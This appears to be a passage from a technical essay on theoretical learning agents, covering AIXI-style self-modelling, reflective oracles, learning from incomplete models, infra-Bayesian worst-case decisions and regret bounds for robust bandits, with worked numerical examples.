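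In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such an adversarial sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it learns in practice. They also show that Solomonoff's normalization removes the problem for every deterministic computable environment, but the random case remains open. The common claim that AIXI-style agents fail when they model themselves is therefore less well proven than people often assume.

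*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies, which serves as its self-model. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as the self-model predicts. The convergence argument requires the agent's actual policy to be in the class of policies it considers, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that reflective oracles provide such a class. The argument also assumes that a single arbitrary action doesn't make the self-model's later choices much worse than optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that Solomonoff mixtures violate this condition, and instead obtains convergence for agents that plan further and further ahead.

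In that paper, each hypothesis is a whole universe, represented as a joint distribution over the agent's actions and percepts. Its main construction is the *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture over machines that can query an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts. The oracle reveals only whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability greater than a given threshold p. Such a mixture exists for every suitable prior, and it learns every universe in its class in total variation.

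The inductor is closer than a reflective oracle to Solomonoff's original predictor, because machines that run forever add nothing to its forecasts. But all agents that use the same inductor must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and an unlimited planning horizon.

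Treating actions as evidence can also change which equilibrium the agents reach. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an agent believes that, with probability c, the other player will make the same choice it does. The expected payoff is 3c for cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) for defecting, so cooperating is better when c exceeds 5/7. A prior that favours short programs gives such beliefs more weight, because describing two similar agents takes less code than describing two unrelated ones. Under a grain of truth, these agents converge to what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent responds optimally to its beliefs about the universe, including how its actions are correlated with those of others. So a proof that uses a grain of truth to obtain a Nash equilibrium must also assume that agents don't treat their own choices as evidence about other players.

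### Agents without an oracle

Real agents have no reflective oracle, and the convergence theorems for games need all players to share the same one. Suppose two drivers each choose the side of the road on which the other is more likely to drive. One reflective oracle can answer "left" to both, and another can answer "right" to both. If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they collide. Sharing an oracle in effect fixes an equilibrium in advance for every game the players might play.

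Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to justify for people, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A reflective oracle could also model how people with limited computing power stop reasoning about each other's reasoning, which is at least remotely plausible because the oracle is limit computable. The assumption is weaker for a single agent, since its environment doesn't have to use the oracle. Every computable environment is in the class whichever reflective oracle the agent has.

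This reply shows that mutual prediction involves no logical contradiction, but it doesn't give a guarantee for a computable agent. An environment with enough computing power can calculate such an agent's forecasts and do the opposite. A proof about a computable agent therefore has to exclude such environments explicitly, for example by assuming that nothing in the environment can run the agent's program fast enough to react to its forecasts.

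## Using hypotheses that describe only part of the world

If every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, an agent can predict the even bits without knowing how the odd bits are generated. The odd bits could come from an incomputable source, or from an environment that reacts to the agent's forecasts, so the law of the whole sequence may lie outside every class the agent could use. The agent can still have a true hypothesis about the sequence if its hypotheses don't have to predict the odd bits.

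### How a mixture can miss a simple rule

A mixture of complete laws, which assign probabilities to every bit, can fail to learn that each even-numbered bit copies the one before it, even when one of its hypotheses contains this rule. For example, a mixture might start with a weight of one half on each of two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, each odd-numbered bit is a fair coin flip, and the next bit repeats it with probability 1. Under hypothesis B, each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and the next bit repeats it with probability 0.9.

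Suppose the data are all 1s. A loses one bit on every pair, all of it on the odd bit, while B loses 0.15 bits on each symbol, or 0.30 per pair. After 100 pairs the odds in favour of B are about 2⁷⁰ to 1, and from then on the mixture gives the copied bit a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis on everything it predicts, so A's poor forecasts for the odd bits outweigh its perfect forecasts for the even ones. The regret bound doesn't prevent this, because the mixture's lower loss on the odd bits more than offsets its continuing loss on the even ones.

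Solomonoff's mixture predicts this sequence of 1s well because the sequence is computable. But Kusum recounts that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that the mixture can fail on other sequences in which each even bit copies the one before it. They constructed such a sequence by using the mixture's own forecasts to choose the odd bits. At infinitely many even positions, the mixture gives the correct bit a probability below a fixed number less than 1.

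They also proved that Solomonoff's normalized predictor learns every computable rule of this kind. The two predictors differ only in how they treat leaked probability, so the mixture in their example must in effect give the missing probability to the possibility that the sequence ends there, not to the wrong bit. A proof about selected bits should therefore use the normalized version, and so far it also needs a deterministic rule. If each even bit is 1 with probability 0.2 regardless of the odd bits, it is still unknown whether the normalized forecasts for the even bits converge to 0.2.

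### Sets of laws as hypotheses

An *incomplete model* is a set of laws, and the model is true if the set contains the true law. These sets are usually *credal sets*, which are convex and closed, meaning they contain all averages and limits of their members. For a single bit, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. We can therefore describe a whole sequence by giving, for every history, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability that the next bit is 1. For the copying rule, l = 0 and u = 1 before each odd bit, and l and u both equal the previous bit before each even bit.

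Realizability here means that at least one model on the agent's list contains the true law. If the bounds must be computable, there are only countably many such models, so each can have a positive weight. Yet the copying rule alone contains uncountably many laws, since the odd bits can form any infinite sequence. The agent puts no prior on the laws inside a model, so none of them needs positive weight and the agent has no measurability condition to check. A Bayesian prior over the same laws would have to make some patterns of odd bits more probable than others.

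Countably many models also cover every coin. For example, a coin with bias 1/√2 fits the model "the bias is between 0.70 and 0.71 on every flip" and infinitely many narrower models with rational endpoints.

This kind of realizability can also be too easy to satisfy. The model with l = 0 and u = 1 at every history contains every law, so any list that includes it contains a true model. But learning that model doesn't constrain any forecast. The guarantee is only as informative as the narrowest true models on the list.

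Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2017 that a single forecaster can learn a countable list of incomplete models. As Kusum describes the theorem, if the models meet certain conditions on what they imply after a given history, the forecasts converge with probability 1 to each model that contains the true law. Kosoy measures closeness with a normalized Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, which depends on how much probability we would have to move, and how far, to turn one law into another.

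### An error bound for partial rules

Kusum obtains an explicit error bound for interval models with computable bounds. The predictor ξ is the version of Solomonoff's mixture whose hypotheses can query a reflective oracle. The result appears in an August 2026 project report for the PIBBSS research fellowship, with no mention of a journal, conference or peer review. The proof is short enough to check by hand.

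Given a model that contains the true law, we build a comparison hypothesis ν from the forecasts of ξ. When a forecast of ξ lies inside the model's interval, ν makes the same forecast. Otherwise, ν forecasts the nearest endpoint. A machine with the oracle can calculate the forecasts of ξ to any accuracy, so it can also calculate those of ν, and ν therefore belongs to the class. This step doesn't work for Solomonoff's original mixture, whose forecasts are only limit computable.

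Because ξ dominates ν, its log loss on any sequence exceeds ν's by at most (K + C) ln 2 nats, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes both bounds and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Under the copying rule, ξ and ν make the same forecast for each odd bit, so their losses on those bits cancel, however good or bad the forecast is. With a mixture of A and B, the losses don't cancel this way.

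Moving a forecast into the interval also improves it on average. Let p be the true probability, which lies in the interval, and let q be the forecast of ν. With h(p, q) again the expected loss per flip from using bias q when the true bias is p,

h(p, f) − h(p, q) ≥ h(q, f) ≥ 2(q − f)².

The second step is Pinsker's inequality. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.7, the forecast is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.6, the three quantities are 0.289, 0.154 and 0.08. The left-hand side is the expected extra loss of ξ at that step, and these extra losses can't add up to more than B. If dₜ is the distance from the forecast to the interval at step t, it follows that

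2 E Σₜ dₜ² ≤ B.

The distance therefore goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected number of steps on which it exceeds ε is at most B/(2ε²). If K and C total 50 bits, B is 34.7 nats, and the forecasts miss the interval by more than 0.1 on at most about 1,733 steps on average over the infinite future. The 50-bit figure is only an illustration, because Kusum doesn't calculate C.

The bound holds for every law in the set, including incomputable ones and those in which an adversary chooses the unrestricted bits after calculating the forecasts. For example, suppose a learner sees a stream of inputs, each followed by a label. If a computable rule determines the labels, the learner's probability for the correct label goes to 1, even if an adversary picks the inputs. If the rule only gives each label a probability, the forecasts converge to that probability. This answers the question about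 the 0.2 bits for the reflective predictor but not for the ordinary normalized one. Kusum extends the theorem to events that depend on the next m bits, with a bound roughly m times as large.

The same kind of comparison gives a guarantee that holds on every sequence, whether or not any informative model is true. For example, we can look at the steps where the forecast lies between 0.6 and 0.7, giving less weight to forecasts near the ends of that range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted fraction of 1s on those steps eventually gets as close as we like to the range. If it didn't, a hypothesis that shifted these forecasts slightly would outperform ξ by an unlimited amount, which dominance rules out. This property, called *calibration*, is weaker than accuracy. A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 on a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 is calibrated but never learns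 the pattern.

For a finite list of interval models, a similar construction works without an oracle. At each step, we choose a forecast f that equals the weighted average of the models' forecasts, where each model's forecast is f moved to the nearest point in that model's interval. This average changes continuously with f and stays between 0 and 1, so such an f exists, and a program can find it to any accuracy by bisection. We then update the weights by Bayes' rule. The predictor is an ordinary mixture of the comparison hypotheses, so the same proof gives 2 E Σₜ dₜ² ≤ ln(1/w) for a true model with initial weight w. The list needs at least one complete law, such as a fair coin, that keeps the forecasts strictly between 0 and 1.

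If we replace hypothesis A with the copying rule alone, the odd bits no longer lower its weight relative to B. When the data are all 1s, the odds in favour of the copying rule grow by a factor of 1/0.9 with every pair and reach about 38,000 to 1 after 100 pairs. The total loss on the even bits is at most one bit.

### Acting on the worst case

An agent that uses a set of laws has no single expected reward for an action, since the laws in the set may disagree about it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making that grew out of Kosoy's research, evaluates each action by the lowest expected reward that any law in the set gives it. The agent chooses the action for which this lowest value is highest:

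a* = argmax over a of min over P in C of E_P[r(a, b)],

where C is the credal set, b the unknown state of the world and r the reward. Requiring C to be convex and closed costs nothing, because adding averages and limits of laws to a set doesn't change its lowest expected reward.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) illustrates the worst-case rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value the bets on red and black equally within each urn, but value both bets less for the second urn. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because the values of its two bets would have to add up to $100. An agent that follows the worst-case rule and puts the chance of red in the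 second urn between 0.4 and 0.6 values each of its bets at $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out that the rule also follows from natural axioms about preferences, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989.

The rule can protect an agent from an opponent that predicts its choices. Suppose there are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, who can predict both the answers and the agent's bets, chooses which question to ask. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

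A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice does not depend on the answers expects to gain 0.05 per bet and accepts. Whichever answers he plans to give, both are right with probability 1/4. Otherwise, Omega asks a question he will get wrong, so he loses an average of 0.475 per bet (0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 = −0.475).

An infra-Bayesian agent can use the set of all laws that make the four combinations equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega chooses. If it plans to bet on both questions, its worst-case result is −0.475. If it plans to bet on only one, Omega can ask that question exactly when the bet would lose, so the worst case is −0.5. Refusing to bet gives 0 under every law in the set, so the agent refuses.

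This answer depends on Omega predicting everything the agent does. If the agent could flip a fair coin that Omega couldn't predict, it would win half its bets whichever question Omega asked, and could accept them. The example isn't decisive against Bayesian agents either. A Bayesian agent that gave some weight to the hypothesis that Omega looks for losing questions would notice that it was losing three bets out of four and stop betting. The set protects the agent starting with the first bet, and doesn't require it to list the ways Omega might choose questions.

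The general form of infra-Bayesianism uses more than credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that each element of a hypothesis combines a probabilistic part with a constant offset. The offset records the value of outcomes that observations have already ruled out, so that the agent's later choices can agree with its original plan.

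### Learning which set is true

An agent usually has to learn which sets are true while it acts. In a *robust bandit*, each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every action. In each round the agent picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to it, and the agent sees the resulting outcome and collects a reward. The adversary can take the whole past into account, and represents whatever the hypothesis leaves open. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee by repeating one action if it knew the true hypothesis. The regret after T rounds is

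R_T = T · V* − E[total reward].

This standard is weaker than comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) justifies the weaker standard by citing problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the average number of trips but not the split. An algorithm with low regret does nearly as well as the best fixed settings would under the worst possible split.

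For problems like this one, Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires, among other conditions, that each hypothesis restrict only the average outcome, and only through linear equations. This excludes inequalities such as "the average reward is at least 0.3", which often lead to poor regret bounds. If the agent observes only its reward, an equation can only fix the average reward exactly or leave it unrestricted, so the agent generally needs to observe more. The theory is most useful when there are infinitely many actions, because with finitely many, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve regret of order √T without any hypotheses.

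Appel and Kosoy extend the approach to other decision problems, including some where the agent's actions change the environment's state. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, they bound the regret by H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For ten states, two actions and a hundred million episodes of length ten, the bound is about 0.045 per episode, compared with 0.58 for the best earlier bound. They don't provide an efficient algorithm.

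Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which the agent can also compute its choices in polynomial time. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the action to the average outcome. The coefficients can be any real numbers that meet the conditions, so the class of hypotheses is uncountable, and the algorithm uses no prior. The set of solutions to the equations must also not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the ball of outcomes, because near tangency a tiny error in an equation greatly changes the set of possible outcomes. For example, a line tangent to a circle of radius 1 meets it at a single point, but moving the line inwards by 0.005 puts a segment about 0.2 long inside the circle.

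The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid containing the combinations of actions and average outcomes that the agent currently treats as possible. The agent plays the action with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid. Since the ellipsoid starts small and may omit bad outcomes, these worst-case rewards are optimistic.

In a simple version, the agent repeats the action n times and averages the outcomes. If the average lies inside the ellipsoid, the agent has fallen short of V* by at most about 1/√n per round. If it lies outside, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are about log n of them. The total regret is therefore about n log n + T/√n, and choosing n = T^(2/3) makes this about T^(2/3). A better version ends each block of repetitions as soon as the outcomes differ enough from the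 ellipsoid, which reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case of the problem. The algorithm doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis completely, because it can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses. Kosoy and Pathak say that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T, and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs from the researchers' notes.

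Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm would exist only if P = NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over finitely many outcomes. In most of these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard.

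The earlier proof that extends learnability from finite classes to countable ones also works when the hypotheses are sets of laws. Traps remain a problem, because a set can consist of a single environment that contains a trap.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that low regret on every hypothesis doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour in general. Suppose each observation of a 1 adds 10 to the agent's loss, and action Y always adds 1 more than action X. Each hypothesis gives a range for the probability of a 1, and the range is the same in every round, whatever the agent does. Consider a policy that plays Y while the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches to X forever after the first exception.

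This policy has low regret on every such hypothesis. Unless the range runs almost from 0 to 1, the observations soon stop alternating. If the range does run almost from 0 to 1, the adversary does the most harm by always producing 1s. The agent then loses 10 per round, compared with only 6 if the observations alternate. But a real environment isn't an adversary. If its observations alternate, the agent loses 1 more per round than necessary, forever.

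Adding the hypothesis "every second observation is 0" excludes this policy. Always playing X then has an average loss of at most 5 per round, so a policy that can end up losing 6 has high regret. The class will always leave out other sequences, but a defender can reply that a hypothesis can be useful without describing a sequence exactly. Suppose the observation is 1 at every position not divisible by a square larger than 1, which is about 61 percent of positions, and a flawed policy plays Y on this pattern. Under the simple hypothesis "every observation at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0", always playing X loses at most 6.67 per round. The flawed policy can end up losing 7.08, so requiring low regret on this hypothesis excludes it too. How many such hypotheses an agent would need in a realistic environment is unknown.

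The worst-case rule can also look too pessimistic. If Omega chooses questions by tossing a coin, an agent that refuses every bet gives up 0.05 each time. Appel and Kosoy reply that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all the true ones earns roughly at least the highest payoff that any true hypothesis guarantees. The agent therefore assumes the worst only about what the true hypotheses don't specify. For example, if the class also contains the hypothesis that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers, a low-regret agent must earn close to 0.05 per bet whenever that hypothesis is true.

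This reply doesn't cover good luck that no hypothesis explains. If the best true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.5 per round and the environment happens to offer 0.8, an agent can waste 0.3 in every round and still have no regret. For example, an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns could touch it without regret on a day when everything else goes well. The regret bound doesn't rule this out, but natural algorithms probably follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so they would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis made that look worthwhile.

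Hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything except the stove would not close this gap in an environment whose good and bad runs keep getting longer. Each hypothesis would need a fixed period for the average, such as every 100 rounds, and a useful limit over any fixed period would eventually be false.

The remaining difficulty is choosing the sets. Appel and Kosoy argue that sets may be much easier to specify than complete laws. For a household robot, fixed probabilities can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, while a set describes the people around it, who may change their behaviour in response to it. The designer still has to decide how wide to make that set. If it allows people to do anything, the robot may be unable to guarantee a useful reward. If it leaves out something they do, the hypothesis is false and its regret bound no longer applies.
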